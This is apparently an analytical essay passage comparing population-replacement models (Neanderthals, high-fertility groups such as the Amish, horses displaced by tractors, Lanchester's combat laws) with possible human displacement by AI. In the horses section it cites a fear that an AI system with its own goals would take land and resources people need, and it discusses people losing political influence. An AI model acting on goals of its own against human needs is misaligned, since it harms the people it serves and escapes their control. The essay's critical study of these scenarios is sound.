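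All of these models can make Neanderthals disappear, so reproducing the disappearance is weak evidence for any of them. It is weaker still when researchers choose the inputs to match the date, as Flores did with the death rate and Degioanni and colleagues did with fertility. Such a calculation shows how large the proposed cause would have to be. To show that it was the cause, researchers need to measure it independently or test another prediction.

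Some of the explanations also overlap. Geneticists estimated in 2016 that Neanderthals were at least 40% less fit than modern humans because of harmful mutations. Shultz and colleagues count this as an advantage for modern humans, while Vaesen and colleagues describe it as a result of inbreeding, and both can be right. But if an advantage that large had applied fully wherever the groups met, modern humans would have gone from equal numbers to outnumbering Neanderthals 1,000 to 1 in about 15 generations, much less time than even the shortest estimate of how long the two groups coexisted. The fall in fertility that Degioanni and colleagues simulate could also be a result of competition, if modern humans took the best hunting grounds and Neanderthal women had less to eat.

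Evidence would be most useful where the models' predictions differ. If chance decided the outcome, each group should sometimes have taken territory from the other. In that case, Shultz and colleagues would expect Neanderthal remains and DNA deep inside Africa, dated after the two groups met. Archaeologists have found no such remains. Geneticists have found a little Neanderthal DNA in African populations, but attribute most of it to modern humans who moved back from Eurasia. Kolodny and Feldman reply that archaeologists see only the history that ended in replacement, and that even random histories often look like a steady advance in their final stages.

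More accurate dates for Neanderthal and modern human sites could distinguish internal decline from competition. If Neanderthals regularly disappeared from valleys that modern humans had not yet reached, that would support explanations like the one Vaesen and colleagues propose. If they survived longest where modern humans arrived last, as the disputed late dates from southern Iberia suggest, competition or disease would be more likely. We could not tell from either pattern how large an advantage modern humans had.

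The Neanderthals are therefore poor evidence that a slightly superior competitor, human or artificial, must replace an inferior one. Some of the explanations that don't assume modern humans had an advantage don't apply to AI either. Chance can eliminate a population of 100 bands within thousands of years, but it would take billions of generations to eliminate eight billion people, and people today have no shortage of potential mates. However, a large population offers little protection from a small, persistent excess of deaths over births. At a decline of 0.22% a year, eight billion people would last about 10,400 years, only about twice as long as 70,000 Neanderthals.

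## Differences in fertility and the transmission of culture

Neanderthals passed their ancestry to all their children, but a child of Amish parents may not stay Amish. When groups differ in beliefs or habits, their growth depends on how many children they have and how many of those children stay in the group.

### Children, leavers and converts

Let c be the number of surviving children per parent, which is half the number per woman if both parents belong to the group. Let q be the retention rate, the share of children who stay in the group as adults, and v the number of converts per member in each generation. The group then multiplies in each generation by

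c × q + v.

If women have six children each, c is 3. With 60% retention and no converts, the group multiplies by 1.8 per generation. With 30% retention it multiplies by 0.9, so it shrinks despite its large families.

| Children per woman | Growth factor with 85% retention | Growth factor with 60% retention | Retention needed to avoid shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.9 | 67% |
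| 4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 6 | 2.55 | 1.8 | 33% |

A group can shrink while the population descended from it grows, because people can leave the group without dying. If 100 people belong to the group with six children per woman and 30% retention, they have 300 children, of whom 90 stay. The group is then a tenth smaller, although the new generation is three times as large as the old one. A language or religion can disappear in this way from a population that is growing fast.

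A group can also grow without having many children. The Shakers, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, reached several thousand members in the 19th century through converts and adopted children. Their c was zero, so they needed one recruit per member in each generation to maintain their numbers. They nearly died out once recruits became rare. A group with 1.5 children per woman and full retention needs only one recruit for every four members.

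### Learning from parents, elders and peers

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, developed a mathematical theory of how people acquire ideas and habits. They distinguish three types of transmission, which are vertical (from parents to children), oblique (from older non-parents, such as teachers) and horizontal (between peers). In Stanford News' *Q&A with Stanford's Marcus Feldman on the extension of biology through culture*, Feldman says that people tend to get religious attitudes and political preferences from their parents, which makes these slow to change, and tastes in food, clothing and entertainment from their peers.

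*Model 6*, a tutorial based on their equations, compares the speeds. Parents who share a trait always pass it on. If only one parent has trait A, the child adopts it with probability 1/2 + s/2, where s measures how strongly people prefer A. If p is the share of people with trait A, it rises in each generation by

s × p × (1 − p),

just as the share of a favoured gene does. With horizontal transmission, each young person instead observes n peers, and those who lack A adopt it with probability s if at least one of the n has it. The share then rises by

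s × (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)^n).

While A is rare, this makes it spread about n times as fast. If s is 0.1, A takes about 48 generations to go from 1% to 50% through parents, but only 14 through five peers. Real peers influence each other many times within a generation, so the difference can be larger.

Parents and peers can also favour different traits. For example, parents might favour not smoking while peers favour smoking. In one of the tutorial's simulations of this kind of conflict, both traits persist, and about 60% of people end up with the one their peers favour.

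Low fertility can spread this way even though people with fewer children have fewer descendants. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016) describes a model in which parents want their children to be educated, and teachers then pass on a preference for small families. In another model, a preference for low fertility spreads against strong natural selection, as long as people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform by having large families. Feldman mentions a fast change of this kind in China, where the number of children most people wanted fell from about three to two or fewer in roughly one generation. The preference for having a son changed much more slowly.

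### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish, a Christian group that restricts its use of modern technology, are relatively closed to outside influence, so children hear fairly consistent views about family size. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people live in North America. It attributes their growth to families averaging five or more children, at least 85% of whom remain Amish. Few outsiders join. The director of the college's research centre gave the radio station WYSU (2024) higher figures of six to seven children per family and nearly 90% retention.

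The Amish would multiply by 2.1 per generation with five children and 85% retention, and by about 2.9 with the director's figures. Their actual growth was between the two. The population rose by 32% from 2017 to 2026, or about 3.1% a year, a rate that multiplies it by 2.4 over a 28-year generation and doubles it every 22 years, close to the 20 years that the college gives. It grew by only 2.5% in the latest year, though a single year's estimate may not mean much.

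If the Amish kept growing at 3.1% a year and the rest of the US population stayed at 340 million, the Amish would become the majority in about 215 years. Elizabethtown College makes no such forecast, and the date depends heavily on family size. At 85% retention, it would take about 770 years with three children per woman, and the Amish would shrink with fewer than 2.35. Growth also requires land and work. The Amish start settlements for reasons that include affordable farmland and specialised jobs outside farming, and they founded 43 in the past year. If more of them had to work among outsiders, retention might fall.

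Haredi Jews, the most strictly religious part of Israel's Jewish population, have about 6.5 children per woman. In 2017 Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics projected that their share of the country's population would rise from about 11% in 2015 to 32% in 2065. For that to happen, the ratio of Haredim to everyone else would have to grow by about 2.7% a year for 50 years.

The number of Haredim would fall only if retention dropped below 31%, but their share of Israel's population would fall if retention were below about 47%, since people who leave also add to the rest of the population. The 47% figure is based on the current Haredi share of about 14% and a fertility rate of roughly 2.5 children per woman among other Israelis. The projection could therefore be far too high even if the number of Haredim never fell.

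### Whether high-fertility groups must take over

If one group always grows faster than the others, its share approaches 100%. Some researchers conclude from this that today's low birth rates can't last, because people who want large families will eventually make up most of the population.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, base a projection on genetic inheritance. They rely on studies of twins and families, which attribute 20% to 40% of the variation in family size in modern populations to genes. This fraction is called the heritability, h². In each generation, average fertility f changes by

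h² × (θ − f),

where θ is the average size of the family that a child comes from. This is larger than the average family, because large families contain more of the children. If half of all women have one child and half have three, the average is 2, but three quarters of the children grow up in families of three, so θ is 2.5. With h² at 0.3, fertility in the next generation rises to 2.15.

Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which θ is always f + 1. With h² at 0.3 and a generation of 30 years, fertility therefore rises by 0.05 children every five years in every country that has completed the transition to low fertility, apart from random variation. In their model, European fertility reaches 2.46 by the end of the century, compared with 1.83 in the United Nations model that they modified. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3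 billion.

A weakness of the equation is that nothing in it ever stops the increase. It has no term for how many children people want, or for changes in work, housing or contraception. Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no new lifestyles or shocks that reduce fertility. Heritability also changes over time. Among Danish women it was close to zero before the transition to small families and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it.

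An earlier forecast of this kind was wrong. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad increase towards above-replacement levels, driven by the selection of high-fertility genotypes. Instead, between 2012 and 2024, fertility fell from about 1.9 to 1.6 children per woman in the United States and from 2.0 to 1.6 in France. Much of the earlier rise came from women having children they had postponed.

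This failure shows how easily other changes can outweigh selection. At the rate Collins and Page assume, selection would have added 0.12 children per woman over those twelve years, but American fertility fell by 0.3. By 2024 the United Nations had lowered its own projection for 2100 to 10.2 billion people. Twelve years is less than half a generation, however, so the failure doesn't refute the idea that selection raises fertility in the long run.

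*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models the opposing effects of inherited preferences and new lifestyles on fertility. As Colleran explains, the model starts with a population in which 80% would prefer a low-fertility lifestyle if they encountered one. Once such a lifestyle appears, it spreads and fertility falls. But the people who still prefer large families have more children, who inherit that preference, and fertility recovers. In a second version, people have several preferences that affect family size, and new lifestyles keep appearing. Fertility can then stay low, because people who rejected one lifestyle may adopt the next.

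Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) show in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that the population can shrink even without new lifestyles. In their example, women of a high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80% of those daughters keep the type. Women of a low-fertility type have 0.33 daughters on average, and 25% of those daughters switch to the high-fertility type. The high-fertility type eventually makes up about three quarters of the population, but its numbers and the population as a whole both shrink by 1.3% per generation.

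A small change can reverse the result. If 83% of the high-fertility type's daughters kept their type instead of 80%, the population would grow by 1.8% per generation. We can't tell whether a population will grow or shrink from evidence that people from large families tend to have large families, because the same correlation would appear in the shrinking population that Arenberg and colleagues model.

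*Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* finds that in France, after accounting for social and economic differences, the correlation between parents' and children's family sizes was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of other developed countries had found it stable or rising.

Arenberg and colleagues also point out that high-fertility groups are having fewer children. The number of children women had had by age 30 fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they studied, and in each of the 16 groups they divided India's population into. In the United States, women who attended religious services had more children than those who didn't, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between the generations born in the 1940s and the 1970s.

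Arenberg and colleagues are right that inheritance doesn't guarantee growth. They accept that a group could keep growing if it had enough children and few people left. The Amish easily meet that condition now, but to dominate eventually they would have to keep meeting it for centuries, and measurements of today's families can't show whether they will.

### AI as a source of ideas

An AI system that answers a child's questions acts much like a teacher, so what the child learns from it is a form of oblique transmission. But a teacher reaches perhaps a few thousand pupils in a career, while a single AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people at once.

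Colleran notes that when many people learn from a few, chance has more influence on which ideas spread, just as genetic drift is stronger in a small population. The same reasoning applies to AI. If a billion people got advice from five equally popular models, an accidental bias in one of them could affect 200 million people, whereas the biases of 200 million separate advisers would mostly cancel out.

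AI could also change retention. A group with 5.6 children per woman (2.8 per parent) and 85% retention would grow by a factor of 2.4 per generation, about as fast as the Amish. If children learned other ways of life from AI and retention fell to 35%, the group would start to shrink, even with the same fertility. But AI could also raise retention if a community used AI tutors that taught its own beliefs.

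If AI led people to have fewer children, the human population could fall without any competition for food, land or energy. With 1.6 children per woman, each generation is about 80% as large as the last, and after four generations 41% of the original number remain. With 1.2 children, only 13% remain. The AI population wouldn't have to grow for this to happen. Collins and Page mention that future fertility might depend partly on AI's effects on work and on virtual reality attractive enough to change how people interact. They don't estimate the size of these effects. AI could also raise fertility, for instance by making it easier to combine work with raising children.

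Even if AI lowered fertility, people who kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population. Communities that restrict technology, such as the Amish, might be among them. In the first model by Kolk and colleagues, such people eventually bring fertility back up. In the second, fertility stays low because new lifestyles keep appearing, and AI could make them appear faster.

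## Technological substitution and the fall in the number of working horses

When a new technology does the same job as an old one, its share of the market often follows the same S-shaped curve as the share of a favoured gene variant. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, found that one short formula fitted a wide variety of such replacements remarkably well. If f is the new technology's share, t_h is the year in which it reaches half the market and c is a constant, then

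ln(f/(1 − f)) = c × (t − t_h).

The log-odds of the new technology's share therefore rise in a straight line with slope c. Going from 10% to 90% of the market takes 4.39/c years, or 44 years if c is 0.1 per year.

Peterka's *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (1977) lists the 17 cases behind the model. Synthetic rubber took 58 years to go from a 10% to a 90% share against natural rubber, while the basic oxygen furnace took 10.5 years against the older open-hearth furnace in steelmaking. The main outliers came from rubber during the Second World War, when a large effort to promote synthetic rubber moved its share away from the model's line.

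Peterka also explains why the line should be straight. Suppose each technology pays for its own expansion out of its profits, and both need the same investment per unit of output. Each then grows at a rate equal to its profit per unit, which is the market price minus its production cost, divided by that investment. The price is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one growth rate from the other, and c is the difference in production cost divided by the investment. If the new technology is $1 per unit cheaper to produce and it takes $10 of investment to produce one more unit a year, c is 0.1.

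### Fits that predict badly

Fisher and Pry's table includes plastic replacing metal in cars, with a midpoint in 1981 and a takeover time of 16 years. Most of that curve was a forecast when they published it in 1971. It had plastic reaching 90% by 1989, but cars are still mostly metal.

Early data can mislead even when the replacement goes ahead. If a technology's share rises from 2% to 5% in five years, the formula gives a takeover time of 23 years. If the true second figure was 4%, the takeover time is 31 years. Peterka points out that the model also can't predict a new competitor that doesn't exist yet.

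Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic extended the method to several competitors and applied it to the world's energy sources. Their curves fitted the past shares of wood, coal, oil and gas well. But they projected that coal's share would fall to a few percent early in the 21st century, and coal still supplies about a quarter of the world's energy.

They also applied the method to cars and horses, where it works better. The United States had 3.45 million nonfarm horses and about 460,000 registered cars in 1910. By 1920 it had 2.13 million nonfarm horses and 8.1 million cars, which implies a takeover time of about 13 years. In that decade the horses' share of the combined total fell from 88% to 21%, but their number fell by only 38%. Their number then collapsed to 380,000 by 1925.

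### Horses, mules and tractors on American farms

Most American horses worked on farms, where replacement took much longer. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. Farmers had about a million tractors in 1929 and more than 4.5 million in 1960. The table uses Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of pulling power, in millions of horsepower.

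| Year | Power of animals | Power of tractors | Tractors' share | Log-odds | Farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% | −2.1 | 4% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% | −0.4 | 14% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% | 0.6 | 23% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% | 2.0 | 47% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% | 3.4 | 72% (1959) |

The log-odds rise by 0.137 a year on average, which gives a takeover time of 32 years. The line isn't quite straight, because farmers bought fewer tractors during the Great Depression. Extending a line through the figures for 1920 and 1930 would have put tractors at 90% in 1945, but they reached that share around 1952.

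Between 1920 and 1960, animals' share of farm power fell by a factor of 26, but the power they supplied fell only by a factor of seven, because total power almost quadrupled. If farmers had wanted 26 times as much power in 1960 as in 1920, animals could have lost the same share without declining in number. But demand for pulling power on a fixed area of cropland did not grow nearly that much.

### Why it took four decades

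The tractors of the 1900s were huge and could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, the first general-purpose tractor that could do this, appeared in 1924. Rubber tyres, introduced on new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Before these improvements, a farmer who bought a tractor usually kept some horses for the remaining jobs. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor also had horses or mules.

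As farmers replaced their teams with tractors, horses also became cheaper. By 1925 a mature horse was worth less than half as much in real terms as in 1915. With fewer horses to feed, hay and grain got cheaper too. Olmstead and Rhode argue that these falling prices are why earlier studies found little difference in cost between horses and tractors. In one southern region, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920 because of tractors elsewhere. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part payment for tractors and shipped the horses to the South.

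Manuelli and Seshadri give wages a larger role in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. Working with horses takes more labour than working with a tractor, so farmers have more reason to replace horses when wages rise. Real farm wages stayed flat from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950, when the number of tractors grew fastest. Their model uses the actual wages, prices and tractor quality, and assumes that every farmer maximises profit. It reproduces the S-shaped spread of tractors without assuming that farmers were ill-informed or short of credit, and it fits the decline of horses reasonably well.

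A good fit to Fisher and Pry's S-shaped curve doesn't show that tractors had a constant advantage over horses, because changing wages and improving machines can produce the same shape. Manuelli and Seshadri's wage explanation accounts for what farmers chose at each year's prices, but not for why those prices changed. It takes the price of horses as given, and Olmstead and Rhode show that tractors themselves pushed that price down.

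Four decades is slow but not extraordinary. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90%.

### How the number of horses fell

The number of working horses fell mainly because fewer foals were born. Few owners killed their horses. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms, and many farmers kept their old animals until they died.

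A farm horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed, as well as pasture, shelter and hours of care. Once a tractor did the same work for less, a new horse was no longer worth raising. Olmstead and Rhode measured whether raising a horse was worthwhile by dividing the price of a mature horse by the cost of rearing a colt. They called this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, a measure of investment. When the ratio is below 1, a breeder loses money on every colt. They found that a permanent 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by about 7% to 9%.

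Breeders reacted quickly. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds by the mid-1920s. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

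The number of horses and mules was already falling when most of them were still at work. In the mid-1920s, they provided more than half of the power on farms but only 15% to 30% of the new power that farmers added each year, so anyone who counted only the animals would have noticed the change late.

### Centuries of rising demand

Before the tractor, new technology had usually created work for horses. A horse can pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, so some people expected canals to put most horses out of work. Instead, people shipped far more goods. Railways destroyed some jobs for horses. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches a day ran in early 1830, and only one ran in 1833. But railways also created work for horses, which carried passengers and freight to and from stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

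The historian Lowenstein writes that for nearly 6,000 years, human societies needed more horses as they became richer and more capable. That pattern ended by about 1920, when engines could do almost everything a horse could. People had warned for about a century that machines would replace the horse before they were proved right.

In *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, the economist DeLong contrasts the horse with coal. As steam engines became more efficient, they needed less coal for the same work, but people found so many new uses for cheap steam power that coal consumption rose. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. It raises demand for what a new technology uses, but not for what it replaces, such as the horse. DeLong expects demand for workers who can use AI, such as software engineers, to grow for some time, as it did for coal, but thinks machines could eventually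 take over any particular set of tasks, as they took over the work of horses.

### Leontief, Clark and Jones

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966 and again in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10%. He expected new technology to make human labour steadily less important. So far he has been wrong, as unemployment has mostly stayed well below its 1982 level.

The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote in 2007 that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. This is the usual answer to the argument from comparative advantage, covered in the earlier discussion of doctors and engineers. Tabarrok, who had argued that AI would not make human labour worthless, reports in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that the horse was one of the most common objections he received.

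The best-known recent version is *Horses*, a short talk posted in December 2025 by Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Jones argues that engines improved steadily for two centuries but matched horses suddenly. He says that 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

The official counts contradict this. There were about 3 million horses and mules on farms in 1960, and their number had fallen throughout the 1950s, so there were more than 3 million in 1950. If the 1950 figure were a tenth of the 1930 figure, there would have been more than 30 million in 1930, above the record of 26.7 million. The power of farm animals, which roughly follows their number, fell by 53% between 1930 and 1950.

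Part of the explanation is that Jones's chart shows horses per person, and the American population grew. But the power of farm animals per person fell by only 62% in those 20 years. Jones also says that 93% of the 25 million horses of 1920 were gone "not very long after". The number of horses fell from 25 million to 3 million over 40 years, which is a fall of 88%, or 93% per person. So the decline took about twice as long as the "two decades" in his essay.

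His other evidence comes from his own job. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Six months after Claude became good enough to answer some of them, 80% of the questions he used to get had disappeared, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month. If his colleagues lost the same proportion, the share of questions answered by people fell from 100% to less than 3%. Demand for answers grew almost eightfold, consistent with the Jevons paradox, but Claude handled all of the increase.

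This is one task at a company that builds AI, and Jones says it was only part of his work. But it shows that replacement can be much faster than it was for horses, because an employee can send the next question to Claude at once, while a farmer had reason to keep a healthy horse for years after buying a tractor.

### Wages when AI can do every job

Clark's argument turns on the wage. If an AI system can do a job with h hours of computing, and an hour of computing costs p, no employer will pay a person more than

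p × h

for that job, unless customers specifically want a human. If the computing for an hour of someone's work costs $2, that person can't earn more than $2 an hour. Jones says that Claude costs a thousandth of what he does.

The economist Pascual Restrepo studies an economy in which computing can do all valuable work and keeps growing. In his model, wages approach the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. That value depends on what else the computing could be used for, so wages don't have to go to zero. Labour's share of total income still goes to zero. For example, if total wages stay at $10 trillion a year while total income grows from $20 trillion at 10% a year, wages make up less than half a percent of income after 50 years.

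Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by how much computing they require and assume that AI takes over increasingly demanding ones. If there is a limit to how difficult the tasks people do can be, AI can eventually do them all, and wages rise for a while before they collapse. Wages can rise forever if there is always enough harder work for people to move to. The outcome depends on how human work is distributed across levels of difficulty, which nobody has measured.

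Wages can also fall because investors stop buying equipment for people to use. Suppose part of an economy's output comes from people working with machines, in the amount A_h × L^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where L is the number of workers and K is the value of their machines. The rest comes from fully automated factories, which produce A_r for each unit of capital. Investors move capital to the factories until it earns the same in both places. The wage is then proportional to

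√(A_h³/A_r).

If A_h grows at 2% a year and A_r at 3%, wages rise by 1.5% a year. If A_r grows at 10% instead, wages fall by 2% a year and halve in 35 years, even though people keep getting better at their work. Wages fall unless A_h grows at least a third as fast as A_r.

Manufacturers increasingly designed ploughs and harvesters for tractors, so a farmer in 1940 could use less of the best equipment with horses. Cheaper feed was not enough to keep horses in work, because the farmer's time and the other costs of keeping them did not fall in the same way. AI might lower people's cost of living more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping horses, but if wages keep falling, they will eventually drop below any fixed cost of staying alive.

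### What people have that horses lacked

The tractor replaced people as well as horses. By 1960 it had removed the need for about 1.7 million farm workers, according to Olmstead and Rhode. Yet the American population roughly doubled between 1910 and 1960, because people who left farming could do other work. Displaced workers would not have that option if AI could do the other work too.

The mechanism that reduced the number of working horses doesn't apply to people. Farmers decided how many foals to breed based on what a horse's work was worth, but parents don't plan their families around employers' demand for labour. Fertility in the United States is already below replacement although wages are high. A collapse in wages would reduce the human population only if people could no longer support themselves or chose to have fewer children.

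People can also own property, whereas horses had no claim on the farms they helped to build. Someone who needs $10,000 a year and has $200,000 invested at a return of 5% can live without a wage. But many people have almost no savings. Without a wage they would depend on relatives, charity or the state, though most of them could vote for politicians who promised to support them. DeLong therefore expects the main constraints to be institutions and the distribution of income, not technology.

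Lowenstein is more pessimistic. He notes that people stopped setting aside huge areas of land to feed horses, despite being fond of them, because the land had more profitable uses. In 1915 American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland, and by 1960 they needed only 5 million. He fears that an AI system with goals of its own would have the same incentive to use what people need. Fondness did have some effect, though, since in 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines, almost all for recreation. The comparison also assumes that AI systems, or a few people who own them, would decide how land is used, as farmers did. At present, human owners and the governments that regulate them make that decision.

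Those protections may depend on the value of human labour. Governments need workers to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and workers can strike. If AI supplied the revenue, the weapons and the goods, a government could ignore its citizens with fewer consequences, and people might gradually lose influence over laws on property and voting. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because they keep their votes and incomes after they stop working. But most of them earned their pensions by working, and the money now comes mainly from other people's work.

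## Lanchester's laws on numbers and strength in direct conflict

In the models so far, a population usually declines because crowding, hunger or a lack of work pushes its births below its deaths. In a fight, members of one population kill or disable members of the other. A fight can be over in days, so births hardly matter compared with attrition, the rate at which each side loses fighters to the other. The English engineer Frederick William Lanchester published equations for attrition in a 1916 book on aircraft in war. They imply that how much numbers help depends on whether the larger side can use all its fighters at once.

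### The linear law

Let A and B be the numbers of fighters on two sides. One fighter from A puts a opponents out of action per day, and one fighter from B puts b out of action. Suppose they meet in a narrow pass where they can fight only one-on-one, with L duels going on at any time. Then

dA/dt = −b × L

dB/dt = −a × L.

Dividing one equation by the other removes L. A loses b fighters for every a that B loses, however many are waiting behind the front, so

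a × (A₀ − A) = b × (B₀ − B).

Under the linear law, a side's strength is its fighters' ability times their number, so A wins a fight to the finish if a × A₀ is larger than b × B₀. If 2,000 fighters meet 1,000 of equal ability, the larger side has 1,000 left at the end. The smaller side could match it if its fighters were twice as good.

*Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* (Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons, 2003) notes that Lanchester's own equations for this law describe a different situation, in which both sides fire blindly. Each side's losses are then proportional to A × B, because shots into a crowded area hit more people. The Lotka–Volterra competition model has a term of the same form.

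### The square law

On open ground with aimed weapons, every fighter can attack, and several can attack the same opponent. Each side's losses then depend only on the number of its enemies:

dA/dt = −b × B

dB/dt = −a × A.

Dividing again gives a × A × dA = b × B × dB, and adding up the losses from the start of the fight gives

a × (A₀² − A²) = b × (B₀² − B²).

A now wins if a × A₀² is larger than b × B₀². If 2,000 fighters face 1,000 of equal ability, the larger side has √(2,000² − 1,000²), or about 1,732, left at the end. It loses 268 fighters instead of 1,000, because it starts with twice as many attackers and its lead grows as the other side shrinks. To match it, the smaller side's fighters would have to be four times as good. According to *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008), both sides would then dwindle to nothing together, so the smaller side needs more than four times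 the ability to win.

The last two rows of the table use examples from Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*.

| | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors when 2,000 fight 1,000 equals | 1,000 | 1,732 |
| Individual ability that matches double numbers | 2 times | 4 times |
| Winner if one side is 20% larger and the other 30% better | The better side | The larger side |
| Risk of death for a fighter whose side outnumbers equals 3 to 1 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 18 |

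Fighting also ends sooner under the square law. If each fighter puts 0.1 opponents out of action per day, 2,000 fighters eliminate 1,000 in 5.5 days. In duels at the same rate, the smaller side would take 69 days to fall to its last member.

A small advantage is enough to win under either law, but the winner can still lose most of its fighters. If 1,010 fighters meet 1,000 equally effective opponents under the square law, the larger side wins with only 142 left. Its share of all living fighters rises from just over 50% to 100%, while its own numbers fall by 86%.

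Johnson and MacKay illustrate the effect of terrain with two battles in Wyoming. In 1866, two thousand Sioux surrounded 81 US cavalrymen and killed them all. A year later, a thousand Sioux attacked 26 soldiers and a few armed civilians, but had to approach through a narrow ravine where most of them couldn't shoot, and eventually withdrew. The soldiers in the second battle also had new breech-loading rifles, so terrain was not the only difference.

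### Fits to Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk

Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, tested the square law on the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. The United States landed 54,000 troops at first and 19,000 more within a week, against 21,500 Japanese. Engel estimated that each Japanese soldier put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day, about five times the rate for each American. With these two rates and the dates of the landings, the equations closely reproduced American strength on each day of the battle.

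But many other equations also fit the battle well. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, simulated it more than three billion times with different laws and loss rates. Engel's version had an R² of 0.994, but a wide range of other laws also scored above 0.99, and even the linear law reached 0.90.

The main problem is the lack of daily figures for the Japanese. Stymfal knew only that they started with 21,500 and ended with almost none. His best square-law fit implies that half of them were out of action after about 17 days, while his best linear-law fit implies less than six. A single reliable count from the second week could have ruled out at least one of these curves. Without one, a modeller can fit each law using whatever Japanese numbers best explain the American losses.

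Fitting total strength also hides large errors in daily losses. The Americans lost 1,504 troops on one day and 535 on the next, but Engel's equations give about 900 and 870.

Researchers later turned to two campaigns with daily data for both sides, which are very rare. One was the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, and the other was the tank battle of Kursk in 1943. They used a general formula in which A's losses are proportional to

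B^p × A^q.

In general, a side's strength is proportional to its numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, which gives an exponent of 2. Lanchester's version of the linear law has p and q both equal to 1, which gives an exponent of 1.

In *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995), Bracken found that the linear law fitted best, which would make this power 1. Fricker reanalysed the campaign in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), adding air sorties and the days Bracken had left out, and found that neither law fitted. According to Stymfal, Fricker's best fit had p = 0 and q = 3, which makes the power −2. This may only mean that losses were heaviest when the most troops were in action, though taken literally, it would mean that reinforcements weaken an army.

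The results for Kursk also vary. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that no basic law fitted either battle well or consistently did better than the others. *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004) favours the linear law for Kursk, after splitting the battle into phases and counting only the units that were fighting. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, found that the square law with constant loss rates did not fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War.

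Johnson and MacKay find little evidence for the square law in the outcomes of whole battles, which are usually closer to the linear law. An outnumbered force can take cover or choose ground where its enemy can't use all its troops. The larger side may therefore have a square-law advantage only briefly and in one place.

### Experiments with ants

In 1993, the biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge applied Lanchester's laws to ants and proposed that the square law explains why army ants attack with large numbers of workers that are smaller than their prey. Similarly, *Ant wars* (1996) reports that leaf-cutting ants recruit mainly small workers to fight another nest, although they use large soldiers to defend their own nest against large animals.

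This behaviour is consistent with the square law, but it doesn't show how many ants die in a fight. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons knew of no animal study that had tested the laws against actual casualties. They also doubted that the square law would hold. Lanchester was thinking of guns, which kill opponents but don't protect the people firing them, whereas a stronger ant is both better at killing and harder to kill. If strength helps equally in attack and defence, ants that are twice as strong can match twice as many enemies, even when those enemies can gang up. The number of ants that can usefully attack one opponent is also limited.

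Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) tested the effect of terrain in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*. They began with the video game *Age of Empires II*, whose programmers had not explicitly built in Lanchester's laws. Their article *Ant warfare* (2023) reports that a small army of strong soldiers could defeat up to 50 weaker ones on an open map, while nine strong soldiers could defeat up to 70 on a map with barriers.

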